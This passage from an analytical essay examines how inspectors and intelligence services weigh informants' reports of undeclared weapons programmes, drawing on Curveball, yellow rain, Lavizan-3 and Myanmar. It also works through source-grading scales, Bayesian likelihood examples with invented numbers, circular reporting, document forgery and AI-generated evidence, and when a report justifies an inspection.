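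The CIA concluded that he had lied to get a German visa, and he largely stopped cooperating once he had asylum. RFE/RL reported that in 2011 he admitted inventing the story but said he had done it to bring down Saddam Hussein and was proud of it. Both motives could be true, but he gave the second, more flattering one after the regime had fallen.

There were several warning signs about Curveball. The Germans refused to let Americans question him, saying that he hated Americans and spoke no English. In May 2000 they let a CIA doctor take his blood to test for exposure to a germ in the accident. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators. According to Tyler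 Drumheller, who ran CIA spying in Europe, a BND officer told him over lunch that autumn that Curveball was probably making it up.

Most of these warnings concerned his character, including his drinking and instability, and did not show that his story was false. The satellite pictures were a better reason for doubt. They showed that in 1997, when he claimed to have worked at Djerf al-Nadaf, a wall blocked the route he had described for the trucks. American analysts knew this by 2001 but set it aside because the rest of his story seemed plausible. They speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying satellite pictures.

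In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The agencies attributed their information about the mobile units to several sources, which was only technically true.

| Source | Reports on mobile units | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA withdrew them all in 2004 |
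| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He retracted it in October 2003 |
| A man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but analysts used his report again from July |
| A fourth source | 1 | The Iraq Survey Group could not corroborate it |

About 97% of the reports came from one man whom no American intelligence officer had interviewed. The discredited report came back into use because the DIA had sent out a warning about its source without attaching the warning to the report itself.

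The services also reassured one another. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans kept saying they had three or four sources, so the Germans assumed Curveball was a minor part of the case. Drumheller, who had heard the doubts, assumed the same. At a meeting in December 2002, the CIA's chief analyst on the case said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet. A colleague from the clandestine service retorted that Curveball had got them from the internet too. Other checks confirmed that buildings stood where he said they did, but this showed only that he had been there or had talked to someone who had.

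On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented Curveball to the Security Council as an eyewitness. Three days later a team from UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate that had replaced UNSCOM, spent three and a half hours at Djerf al-Nadaf. The warehouse was locked, so Rocco Casagrande, a microbiologist, crawled in through a metal flap. He tested samples from the floor, the walls and a shower basin outside for the DNA of dangerous bacteria and viruses, and found none. Curveball had said that trucks could enter at either end of the building, but it had no garage doors, and a solid wall about six feet high surrounded most of it.

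The samples alone would not have settled much, since several years had passed and someone could have cleaned the building. The wall was better evidence because it contradicted something Curveball claimed to know first-hand, and satellite pictures showed that it had been there at the time. Inspectors also searched the other sites he had named. Hans Blix, by then the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 7 March, two weeks before the invasion, that inspectors had found no evidence of mobile production facilities.

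The inspection changed little partly because American officials already had an explanation for finding nothing. A CIA memorandum had cited years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the mobile units were "well hidden". On that reasoning, an inspection that found nothing could not refute the accusation. The inspection also came very late. Shortly before Powell's speech, the CIA doctor wrote to his supervisor about his doubts, and the supervisor replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said. This was only one official's opinion, but it is a reason not to blame the war on Curveball alone.

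The Iraq Survey Group went to Djerf al-Nadaf six more times. It found continuous sheet metal at the ends of the building, with no trace of a former door, and established that the walls had been built by 1997. It interviewed more than 60 people, and none of them supported the claim of a mobile programme. At another site, the doorways were too low for the trucks. Still, the group formally concluded only that it could not confirm the programme, because looters had destroyed one site, the staff at others were new, and workers had altered the main warehouse in 1999.

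The evidence about Curveball himself was more decisive. Records showed that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed to have started working on the trucks, and that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall shown in satellite pictures, and when challenged he would suggest that a photograph was doctored. The CIA withdrew his reports two months later.

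A presidential commission found in 2005 that the judgment on biological weapons had rested largely on Curveball. The error had also spread after the invasion, when the CIA identified two captured trailers, which actually made hydrogen, as germ factories and George W. Bush announced that the weapons had been found. Two CIA analysts who had believed Curveball changed their minds after investigating him in Baghdad, and were then transferred out of the weapons centre.

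### Yellow rain

Inspectors could test Curveball's story by visiting a specific site. In the late 1970s, however, refugees from Laos and Cambodia began to describe attacks in war zones that no inspector could enter. Many of the refugees were Hmong, a highland people, some of whom had fought on the American side in the war in Laos. They said aircraft had released various powders and liquids, including a sticky yellow one, after which people fell ill and died. In 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with T-2, a poison that certain moulds make. His government alleged more than ten thousand deaths.

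The refugees had seen people fall sick and die, but they could not know what the yellow drops contained. They had good reason to hate the governments they accused, and also to want outsiders to find the cause, whatever it was.

The American case also drew on interrogations of Laotian and Vietnamese defectors and prisoners, secret intelligence, and yellow-spotted leaves in which laboratories found fungal toxins (Tucker, 2001). The high concentrations and unusual mixtures suggested that the toxins had not formed naturally.

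The laboratory results, however, were inconsistent. Two university scientists, Chester Mirocha and Joseph Rosen, reported toxins in all six of their samples from alleged attack sites. A US Army laboratory tested at least 60 samples from such sites and found none. Suppose that all 66 samples were equivalent, the tests were equally good, and six of the samples contained toxin. The probability that all six would happen to go to Mirocha and Rosen is

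1 / C(66, 6) = 1 / 90,858,768

or about one in 91 million. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation. Something must have differed in the samples, the sensitivity of the tests or the handling, and the calculation cannot tell us which. Critics suspected contamination in the university laboratory.

The UN sent a group of experts, who could interview refugees in Thailand but could not enter Laos or Cambodia. In 1982 they reported that they could not prove the allegations but could not dismiss the circumstantial evidence either. The Secretary-General's mechanism, which did not yet exist, would have faced the same lack of access.

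Investigators consistently found pollen in the yellow spots. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, and Thomas Seeley, who studied bees at Yale, proposed that the spots were the faeces of wild honeybees, which swarms release in showers. According to Distillations, the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested the protein inside. Meselson's team also found that toxin concentrations were not significantly higher on the spotted leaves than on other plants in the region. If the spots were a weapon, the Soviet Union would have had to import digested pollen from Southeast Asia and drop it back there.

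People who reject the bee explanation point out that it does not account for aircraft or thousands of deaths. Meselson attributed the illnesses to natural causes such as cholera and dysentery, and thought the villagers had connected them with the yellow showers. His critics find it hard to believe that people who had lived among bees all their lives would make this mistake, and they still regard the toxin findings as unexplained. They can also argue that the refugees described several kinds of attack, so another chemical might have caused some of the deaths even if every yellow spot came from a bee.

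That argument is logically sound, but accepting it means giving up most of what Haig claimed. He had named a particular toxin and offered the leaves as proof. Investigators who asked for physical evidence probably received whatever was most visible on the leaves, whether or not it was related to the illnesses. The pollen is strong evidence that yellow rain was not a weapon. Determining whether anyone used a different chemical in Laos would have required samples from the victims and the attack sites within days, and nobody could collect them.

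The United States accused a rival of a grave treaty violation on evidence that many scientists later rejected, and as of 2001 it had not retracted the charge. The dispute also harmed the refugees, because the argument about bees became one about whether they were credible. In 2012 the American radio programme *Radiolab* presented the bee explanation as more or less settled, and some Hmong listeners protested that it had dismissed what their families had lived through.

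### Lavizan-3 and the exiles' record

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had announced Natanz, held another press conference on 24 February 2015. Alireza Jafarzadeh, the same spokesman, said that since 2008 Iran had been running a secret underground site called Lavizan-3 inside a military base in the north-eastern suburbs of Tehran, where it developed advanced centrifuges and enriched uranium. AFP's *Iran opposition unveils 'secret' Tehran nuclear site* (2015) reports that he showed satellite images from Google Maps as evidence. The group also showed a photograph of a heavy door, which it said was lined with lead to stop radiation.

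The group attributed its information to sources inside the regime, whom nobody outside could question. It wants to overthrow that regime, and it made the claim while Iran was negotiating a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers. It said the site violated the talks. The Washington Times (2015) reported that when members of Congress raised the claim the next day, Secretary of State John Kerry replied that the United States was "well aware of" the facility and had it on a list. He did not say what the facility was for, and such a list could also include a military passport office.

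Officially, the site produced passports and identity cards. In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015), Phillip Baxter, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, compared the claim with public satellite images. He found no visible truck tunnel, electrical substation or high-voltage line, although the enrichment plant at Natanz has a large switching station. Winter images showed no patches of melted snow where warm air might escape from an underground hall. In more than a dozen images over ten years, he never saw a motor vehicle on the grounds. The earth above the supposed hall had looked undisturbed since 2004.

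These observations differ in strength. A centrifuge uses little electricity compared with a calutron, so a small research hall might not need a substation. Baxter concedes that an experimental site would have less traffic, and a dozen snapshots in ten years can easily miss a delivery. The undisturbed ground is harder to dismiss, because digging a large hall means moving a lot of earth, although tunnelling in from a neighbouring plot is not impossible.

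The door was the exiles' weakest piece of evidence. Uranium emits mainly alpha particles, which a few sheets of paper can stop, so an enrichment hall has no obvious need for a lead door. The group's earlier mistake about Natanz had made that plant sound less alarming than it was, whereas this one made an ordinary door sound suspicious.

Jeffrey Lewis, who published Baxter's analysis, also found a recent visitor who said the site made identity documents. This visitor was anonymous too, and would have seen only the rooms the host opened. The allegation about Lavizan-3 is very probably false, but no inspectorate has publicly reported on the site. The allegation did little lasting damage, mainly to the group's own credibility, and the negotiators reached their agreement five months later.

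The group's credibility rested on its earlier disclosures, most of which The Jewish Press listed when it reported the new one. Two of the claims below come from other publications. Reuters' *Days Before International Inspectors Are Expected to Visit Two Nuclear Sites* (2003) describes the alleged watch factory, and USIP's *Secret Nuclear Facility* describes the site near Damavand. The group attributed the Damavand claim to 50 sources inside the regime.

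| Announced | Place | Claim | What became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Natanz and Arak | Fuel production and heavy water | Both plants existed; Natanz was for enrichment |
| February 2003 | Kala Electric | Centrifuge testing behind a watch factory | Iran admitted in October 2003 to tests at the company |
| May 2003 | Lashkar-Abad | Laser enrichment | Iran later admitted to laser experiments there |
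| May 2003 | Lavizan-Shian | Secret weapons research | Iran razed the site; the IAEA later concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material there |
| July 2013 | Near Damavand | Underground nuclear site | Iran denied it; nobody has publicly confirmed it |
| February 2015 | Lavizan-3 | Enrichment with advanced centrifuges | Satellite images and a visitor's account contradict it |

The early claims were good, and the later two were not. Five places out of seven is not a reliable hit rate, because the list leaves out many other claims the group made, and a sympathetic newspaper is likely to favor the successes.

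The group's sources may also have changed. Lewis points out that by the late 1990s American intelligence had recruited a member of the smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology to several countries, and had left him in place to identify its customers. If Lewis is right that a government leaked some of the early information to the exiles, the leaker deserves part of the credit for the group's good record in 2002 and 2003, and that record would be a poor guide to what the group's own contacts knew a decade later.

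### Myanmar's workshops

In June 2010 the Democratic Voice of Burma, an exile news organisation, published photographs and documents from Sai Thein Win, a former army major who had left Myanmar. He had trained in Russia as a missile engineer and worked in a military factory. He said the generals wanted a nuclear weapon, and he brought out pictures of equipment he believed was for making one. Unlike the Iranian exiles, he gave his name and could answer questions. But his direct knowledge was of workshops and machine tools, and his claims about the wider nuclear plan relied more on what he had heard from others.

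Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer and former IAEA inspector, analysed the material for the news organisation. Some pictures showed sealed steel vessels of a kind used to turn uranium compounds into metal. Kelley concluded that the equipment, taken together, made sense only for a weapons programme. He also thought the workmanship was so poor that the programme was unlikely to succeed.

The Institute for Science and International Security, whose analysts had identified Natanz from satellite pictures, disagreed. It argued that the same vessels could produce other metals, including rare earths, and that the photographs did not establish a nuclear purpose. Neither side really disputed that the pictures were genuine. They could show the shape of the vessels but not what went into them, and a swab from the inside might have settled the question in a week.

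The IAEA was badly placed to investigate. Myanmar had a safeguards agreement, but an old exemption for states with very little nuclear material suspended most of the inspectors' rights. Myanmar had no Additional Protocol, so inspectors could not use complementary access either. The government denied having a weapons programme. Jim Webb, an American senator who favoured talking to the generals, called off a visit because of the allegations, so the report set back diplomacy before anyone had tested it. Myanmar signed the Additional Protocol in September 2013, after the country began to open up. No inspector has publicly confirmed Kelley's reading or ruled it out.

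### What the tips in Iraq yielded

The closest thing to a count of how often tips lead to findings comes from Iraq, where UNMOVIC inspected sites suggested by intelligence services between November 2002 and March 2003. These tips came mainly from states, especially the United States and Britain, though informants such as Curveball may have been the source of some.

UNMOVIC made more than 730 inspections at 411 sites, according to *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War* (Aita, 2003), and only a minority of the sites came from tips. Blix later told a British inquiry that his inspectors had checked about three dozen sites named by British and American intelligence, Arab News reported. In June 2003 he said that only three tips had produced anything, none of it weapons of mass destruction (Los Angeles Times, 2003). In an interview published by the IAEA, he described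 the three finds as a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads, so about 8% of the three dozen sites had yielded anything.

The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the war, records that Britain had given UNMOVIC inspectors about 30 pieces of intelligence on 19 sites. The inspectors visited seven of the sites, examined part of an eighth and searched a ninth with ground-penetrating radar. They had not inspected the other ten when the war began.

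Blix said he was disappointed by the quality of the intelligence (Penketh 2003, *Blix*). His deputy, Dimitri Perricos, had said in January that some tips were useful and others were speculation. But the 8% reflects what there was to find as well as how good the tips were. No informant could have led inspectors to a stockpile that Iraq had destroyed in 1991. That same year, when Iraq did have a large programme to hide, tips from governments helped inspectors find it.

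Blix did not rule out that the American and British teams then searching occupied Iraq might do better. They could go anywhere, question anyone and stay as long as they liked, but they found only chemical munitions left over from before 1991.

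## Judging whether a report is credible

Officials usually have to judge a report before any inspector has seen the site. They can ask what the source was in a position to know, how accurate the source has been before, and whether the story is consistent. They can also look for details they can check without the source, other people who say the same thing, and signs of forged or planted evidence. A good answer to one of these questions can partly make up for a poor answer to another, so they work badly as a checklist.

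### Taking a report apart

A source's access limits how credible their report can be. Even an honest source can only pass on what others said about things they did not witness, so an interviewer needs to sort each claim by whether the source saw it, heard it or guessed it. For Sai Thein Win, this would separate the workshops he saw in Myanmar from the supposed nuclear plan, which he heard about or guessed.

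Past accuracy is a good guide if the new claim resembles the old ones and comes from the same people. It is uncertain whether the Iranian exiles' claims about Natanz and Lavizan-3 meet both conditions. Most whistleblowers have no track record because they report only once.

Consistency is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because liars can rehearse and honest people get dates wrong, as Alibek did in a memoir that otherwise seems broadly accurate. A contradiction is more damaging when it concerns something the source must have known well. For example, someone who worked in a warehouse for months may forget the year but should remember a wall across the entrance.

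The most useful details are those that inspectors can check themselves and that the source would be unlikely to get right if the accusation were false. The Iraqi engineer's explanation of the power supply at Tarmiya met this standard, but the existence of the buildings Curveball described did not. An interviewer can test for this kind of knowledge by withholding something inspectors already know and seeing whether the source mentions it. Leading questions spoil the test because they can give away the answer.

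Some of the best witnesses don't understand the significance of what they saw. *Societal Verification* (Hinderstein and Hartigan, 2012) mentions a person who posted on Twitter about the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as it happened, without knowing what it was. Such a witness can be mistaken, but has no reason to invent an accusation because they don't know they are making one.

### Grades from A1 to F6

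*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes the standard 6×6 scale that intelligence officers use to grade information from human sources, known as the Admiralty System or the NATO System. They give the source a letter and the information a number. British naval intelligence devised the scale during the Second World War.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
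|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Officers should grade the source and the information separately. An excellent source with a very unlikely story gets A5, and a known liar whose story other sources confirm gets E1.

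The scale is least useful for the reports that matter most here. A source nobody has used before gets an F, and information with no basis for comparison gets a 6. A stranger's report of an unsuspected plant may therefore be rated F6, which means only that nobody can yet judge the source's reliability or the report's accuracy.

The number grade also partly measures how surprising a report is. Under a NATO standard from 2003, information is graded 5 if it contradicts earlier reports or conflicts markedly with the established pattern. The Iraqi engineer's account might well have received a 5, since American analysts had discounted calutrons. The trucks Curveball described fitted what analysts already suspected. Surprise is a legitimate reason for doubt, but an analyst who lowers a report's grade because violations are rare counts the same doubt twice if they later discount the report again for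 that reason.

Experiments suggest that people also use the grades inconsistently. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they compared differently graded reports about two camps and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. In the other, they gave a probability for each combination of grades. A captain who chose the camp with the A3 report over the one with the C1 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases, the two answers conflicted or the probabilities were tied, and the vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least sometimes.

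Officers who assign the grades have trouble keeping them separate. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite a 1968 study in which the most common codes were the matching ones, such as A1, B2 and C3. They also cite work from 1978 suggesting that officers may infer the number from the letter. If so, a code such as B2 may reflect only one judgment.

Kelly and colleagues ran two experiments, the first on 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and the second on 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six codes with no message attached. On sliders from 0 to 100, they rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered all the questions twice except the one about trustworthiness, in separate blocks, so the researchers could see whether their answers changed.

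Better grades of either kind led to higher ratings. When the grades conflicted, the wording of the question affected which one people favoured. Analysts rated E1 information slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but they rated A5 information more trustworthy. In two of three comparisons, the public also gave the source more weight when judging trustworthiness. Officials may therefore get different rankings of reports depending on whether they ask about trustworthiness or accuracy.

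It is less clear whether clashing grades make people's answers less stable. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found that they do in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, which reported two small experiments with 57 participants altogether. Kelly and colleagues suspected that this result came from the scoring rule, which tended to record smaller errors for extreme ratings, because matching codes such as A1 and E5 attract extreme ratings. They designed a rule with a mild bias in the opposite direction and applied it to the older data. On this rule, where zero means the same answer both times, the average error was 0.20 for mildly clashing codes such as A3, 0.23 for A5 and E1, and 0.30 for matching codes.

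A fairer test compares codes that all receive middling ratings. Among these, the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, but only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. The clash may have some effect, but a larger sample would be needed to tell.

These experiments are limited because analysts don't normally judge a code without a message. Only 62% of the analysts in the 2025 study said they knew the scales, which may be why they performed much like the public. More importantly, the studies measured whether each person's ratings were consistent. An analyst could give A1 the same rating every time and still be wrong about how often A1 reports are true.

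Kelly and colleagues mention one possible replacement, proposed by Icard. It has nine categories, each with a description, which combine an honest, imprecise or dishonest source with true, indeterminate or false content. Unlike a D rating, these categories separate a careless source from a lying one. But the analyst has to judge whether the information is true, which is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

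### An illustrative calculation

Probabilities are more useful than letters here because there is a rule for combining them. The *base rate* is how probable a violation is before anyone takes the report into account. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable such a report is if the violation exists than if it does not. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

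where the odds are the probability of a violation divided by the probability that there is none.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of sites like the accused one hide a violation, so the odds of a violation before the report are 2/98, or about 0.020. If there is a violation, the probability that someone makes a report like this one is 0.30. If there is none, the probability is 0.01, because people sometimes lie or misunderstand what they see. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.01 = 30, so the report raises the odds to about 0.61, which is a probability of about 38%.

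Of 10,000 such sites, 200 would hide a violation, and 60 of those would be reported. Of the 9,800 sites with no violation, 98 would also be reported. So 60 of the 158 reports would be true. A report is strong evidence of a violation, but it is still more likely to be false than true because so many more sites have no violation.

If the source is hostile to the accused state and has a 0.10 probability of making this claim about an innocent site, there will be 980 false reports. Only 60 of the 1,040 reports, or about 6%, will then be true.

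Inspectors could then look for other evidence, such as uranium particles in dust from outside the fence. If that evidence is independent of the report and ten times more likely when there is a violation than when there isn't, finding it multiplies the odds of a violation by ten and brings the probability back to 38%. A newspaper article that only repeats the hostile source's claim would leave the odds unchanged.

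| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 2% |
| Report from a source with no stake | 30 | 38% |
| Same report from a hostile source | 3 | 6% |
| Hostile source and a copy of its report | 3 | 6% |
| Hostile source and an independent finding | 30 | 38% |

The base rate is the hardest of these numbers to defend. With a base rate of 0.5%, the report from the source with no stake would put the probability at 13%, and with a base rate of 10% it would put it at 77%. Two honest analysts could disagree this much about the same report because they started with different views of the accused state. Writing the numbers down won't settle the disagreement, but it will show them that they disagree about the state's history rather than the informant's credibility.

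Ordinary reasoning seems to follow Bayes' rule at least roughly. The rule predicts that the content of an argument and the reliability of its source multiply each other's effect, because strong evidence from someone you can't believe is worth very little. Hahn, Harris and Corner found this multiplicative pattern in two experiments. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest the same pattern, since a better information grade raised ratings more when the source grade was high.

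### When two reports are really one

*Circular reporting* happens when one claim reaches officials by several routes and they mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. It was part of what went wrong with Curveball.

Mistaking a copied report for an independent one can lead to a large overestimate of the probability. The report from the source with no stake gave 38%. A second report of the same quality multiplies the odds by another factor of 30 and raises the probability to 95% if it is independent, but leaves it at 38% if it is a copy.

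Often nobody knows which it is. Let c be the probability that the new report merely repeats the old one, and assume that copying is equally likely whether the original was true or false. The likelihood ratio of the new report is then

(c + (1 − c) × 0.30) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.01)

| Chance that the new report is a copy | Its likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 95% |
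| 10% | 3.4 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 100% | 1 | 38% |

Even a 10% chance that a new report was copied from an earlier one removes most of its value. Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence because they would seldom make the same false accusation by accident. When copying is possible, it is the most likely explanation for two false reports that agree.

To find out whether reports have separate sources, officials have to trace each one back to the person who saw something. Shared mistakes are a useful clue, since two accounts that give the same wrong name for a factory probably have a common origin. An international inspectorate can rarely trace reports itself, because governments won't name their informants. It could at least ask each government whether another intelligence service has also questioned its informant, though the government may not know.

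Sources who haven't copied from each other can also share errors, as Pasechnik and Alibek might have. Their agreement was strong evidence about the laboratories they had run, but it would have been much weaker evidence about decisions in the Politburo.

### What motive changes

In the example, the source's hostility raised only the probability of a report when there is no undeclared activity. That probability went from 0.01 to 0.10, which reduced the likelihood ratio from 30 to 3. A ratio of 3 is weak evidence, but it still triples the odds of undeclared activity.

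A source's bad motive does not always justify ignoring its report. Ignoring a report completely means giving it a likelihood ratio of one, which is right only if the source were equally likely to make the accusation whether or not it was true. That may be the case for a propaganda office, but it is less likely for an intelligence service that also wants inspectors to believe its future reports. Some people still think a bad motive should disqualify a source altogether, and Iran took roughly this position in 2024 on documents that it said came from Israel.

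Disqualifying hostile sources would also exclude the people who look hardest. Those watching a state with something to hide are mostly its enemies, and neutral observers seldom take the trouble. But effort cannot make up for a habit of making false accusations. If the hostile source in the example were twice as likely to discover and report a real violation, at 0.60, the probability of a violation would rise from 6% to 11%. Even if it reported every real violation, the probability would reach only 17%.

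A better argument for disqualification is that if inspectors act on whatever a hostile service sends, the service has a reason to send forgeries, and every later report from it is worth less. That risk is real, but it seems more sensible to lower a source's standing after a proven fabrication than to reject it in advance.

An informant's motive matters most at the beginning, when someone has to decide whether to send inspectors and part of the case rests on the informant's word. It matters less with each fact that inspectors establish independently. Some people think motive is irrelevant because coordinates are right or wrong whoever supplies them, but this is true only once inspectors can check everything for themselves. When they have taken their own samples from inside a building, the informant's grudge hardly matters, unless the informant could have planted the material.

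A biased source can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing what to report. Suppose an exile group studies 50 innocent sites, and each has a 2% chance of looking suspicious by coincidence. The chance that at least one of them looks suspicious is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

A group that has examined 50 sites can publish accurate photographs of one and say nothing about the other 49. It would help to ask how many sites the group examined before it chose this one, and what it left out.

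A report can be more credible when its source had a reason to say the opposite. Hussein Kamel could have made himself more useful to Saddam Hussein's enemies by claiming that Iraq still had its weapons, but he said it had destroyed them. His claim deserved some extra weight, but not much, because he had run the weapons industries and may have wanted to play down what they had left behind.

The timing of any reward also matters. An informant who gets asylum for an interesting story has little reason to be accurate afterwards. Paying informants only if inspectors find something gives them a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to plant evidence.

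### Satellite images and open sources

*Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), by the American nuclear-risk group NTI, describes how outsiders might corroborate a suspicion. In its fictional example, a blogger posts a commercial satellite image of a new building and asks readers what it is. Imagery analysts, engineers and people who speak the local language build a circumstantial case. Meanwhile, officials search local media, look for photographs taken nearby and ask companies whether anyone has tried to buy hard-to-get materials.

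Purchase records are especially useful for checking a report because the companies that keep them usually had no part in the accusation. Archived satellite images have the same advantage if they predate any claim about the site. An informant may know what is in the archive but can't easily change it.

The value of an image as evidence depends on what it would show if the accusation were false. An image of a large building in the right place adds little if the informant could have seen the building from the road. Images can also count against a report. Suppose digging an underground hall would leave visible spoil 80% of the time, and a good series of images shows none. The likelihood ratio is about 0.20/1 = 0.2, which would reduce the 38% in the earlier example to 11%.

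Analysts can also mistake more frequent photography of a site for more activity there. Before the invasion of Iraq, American analysts saw increasing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites. The presidential commission that examined the Curveball case noted that satellites had also begun photographing the sites more often, which accounted for some of the apparent increase. Analysts had also treated a certain type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons, although such trucks had ordinary uses.

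More observers help when they know what they are looking for. In 2009 the American defence research agency DARPA put ten large red balloons in parks across the United States and challenged teams to find them. According to Hinderstein and Hartigan, the winning team, from MIT, recruited nearly 5,400 people in about 36 hours and located all ten in under nine hours. Anyone can recognise a red balloon, but most people could not tell a secret enrichment plant from a warehouse, so a crowd searching for one would send in many false reports.

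Hinderstein and Hartigan ask whether public information's contribution to verification can be quantified. If it can't, they warn, the information may be of marginal benefit and could even do harm. Likelihood ratios are the natural way to quantify it, but they require knowing how often analysts see something suspicious at innocent sites. One could measure this by mixing images of known factories, known weapons plants and ordinary warehouses and asking analysts to sort them without any background information. Such a test would be a reasonable first step toward the "sound, tested, and validated procedures" NTI wants.

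Public analysis can also put officials in an awkward position. NTI doubts that governments are prepared to handle private conclusions that differ from what outside experts have published. A government with secret evidence that a building is harmless may have to let public suspicion grow or reveal how it knows.

### Forged documents and AI-made evidence

In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The agency had compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the form, contents and signatures did not match. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

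A forger with a modern language model would be less likely to name the wrong minister. The model can also imitate the style of official letters and produce a hundred pages of engineering notes that agree with one another. The IAEA relied partly on this kind of agreement when it judged its evidence on Iran credible in 2011. Agreement is weaker evidence now that faking it no longer takes a team of specialists.

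Even a perfect document can prove only a limited amount, because someone might have produced it if there were no violation. If the probability of that is f, the likelihood ratio cannot be higher than 1/f, however detailed the document is. With the base rate of 2% and f at one in a thousand, the best possible document raises the probability of a violation to 95%. If easier forgery raises f to one in twenty, the best possible document raises that probability to only 29%. These numbers are also invented, and nobody knows the real value of f, but it has surely gone up.

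In *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*, Kerr writes that only great powers could run massive covert campaigns to manipulate information about arms control during the Cold War, and that digital tools have since made such campaigns faster and cheaper. Kerr was concerned about faked technical data as well as faked pictures and recordings of leaders. AI-generated videos of strikes that never happened later spread widely on social media during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. An inspectorate that gathers open-source information automatically could collect the same fake from several accounts and mistake the accounts for separate witnesses.

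Accused states can also use AI to fabricate evidence of innocence, such as production records for a vaccine plant, or dismiss a real photograph as AI-made. Curveball similarly suggested that a satellite picture was doctored. That excuse was weak in 2004 but sounds more plausible now, so an authentic photograph alone may persuade fewer people than it once did.

Software that detects AI-made images offers only limited protection because forgers can adapt to it, and Kerr expects the contest between generators and detectors to continue. Checking where a file came from seems more promising. Inspectors can order an image directly from the satellite company instead of accepting a copy, and ask a competing company for an image of the same place. They can also favour files with a digital signature, a code that shows which device or organisation signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since.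 However, a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a signature doesn't help if someone has broken into the system that signs or stores the files. Kerr recalls that Russian military intelligence tried to hack the OPCW in 2018.

Physical samples and live interviews are harder to fake than files. Planting uranium dust on a ventilation duct takes a person with access to the site, so an AI model can't do it alone. A forger can spend months preparing a document, but a source in a live interview has to answer an engineer's questions without knowing them in advance. If the interview is by text or video, interviewers also have to make sure that an AI model isn't supplying the answers.

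Checks on where a file came from can endanger the informant. The digital signature and metadata that show a photograph is genuine may also reveal whose phone took it, when and where. An informant who removes them for safety sends inspectors a file that looks more like a forgery. As a compromise, an intermediary, such as a lawyer with technical help, could examine the original and tell inspectors only whether it passed. Both the inspectors and the informant would then have to trust the intermediary.

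## Deciding to inspect, and what an inspection can settle

Officials deciding whether to inspect a site have to weigh the possible benefits of a visit against its possible drawbacks. They may sensibly send inspectors to a site where there is probably no weapons plant, because missing a hidden one is much worse than making a wasted trip. They may also stay away from a fairly suspicious site if a visit would find nothing or start a crisis.

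### When a report justifies a visit

Let p be the probability of a violation, d the chance that an inspection finds it if it exists, and V the value of finding it. Let C be the cost of inspecting and F the harm done by accusing an innocent state. An inspection is worthwhile when

p × d × V > C + (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > (C + F) / (d × V + F)

With the invented values V = 100, d = 0.6, C = 2 and F = 5, on a common scale, the threshold is 7/65, or about 11%. In the earlier example, the report from a source with no stake in the matter gave a probability of 38%. The expected gain from a visit is then 22.8 and the expected cost is 5.1, so inspectors should go. The same report from a hostile source gave a probability of 6%, for an expected gain of 3.6 and an expected cost of 6.7, so they should not go.

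The threshold moves a lot when the values change.

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| The state has time to clean up, so d = 0.2 | 28% |
| A false accusation does ten times the harm, so F = 50 | 47% |
| The violation is ten times as serious, so V = 1,000 | 1% |

Inspectors can make only so many visits, so they cannot act on every rumour, even though the last row seems to justify doing so, since people who fear a secret bomb can always argue for a higher V. The IAEA had said it makes such visits "only when necessary", according to Dawn's *IAEA found uranium traces at Iran’s ‘atomic warehouse’, allege diplomats*. If visiting one site means not visiting another, C includes whatever inspectors might have found at the other site, and it rises along with V. In practice, inspectors would rank their leads and work down the list until they ran out of people.

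The formula also omits the benefit a state may gain from a visit that clears it or, if it is guilty, fails to detect its violation. F also depends on publicity, since a quiet visit that finds nothing may do little harm. This is a good reason for the IAEA's habit of not commenting on inspections.

### Asking before visiting

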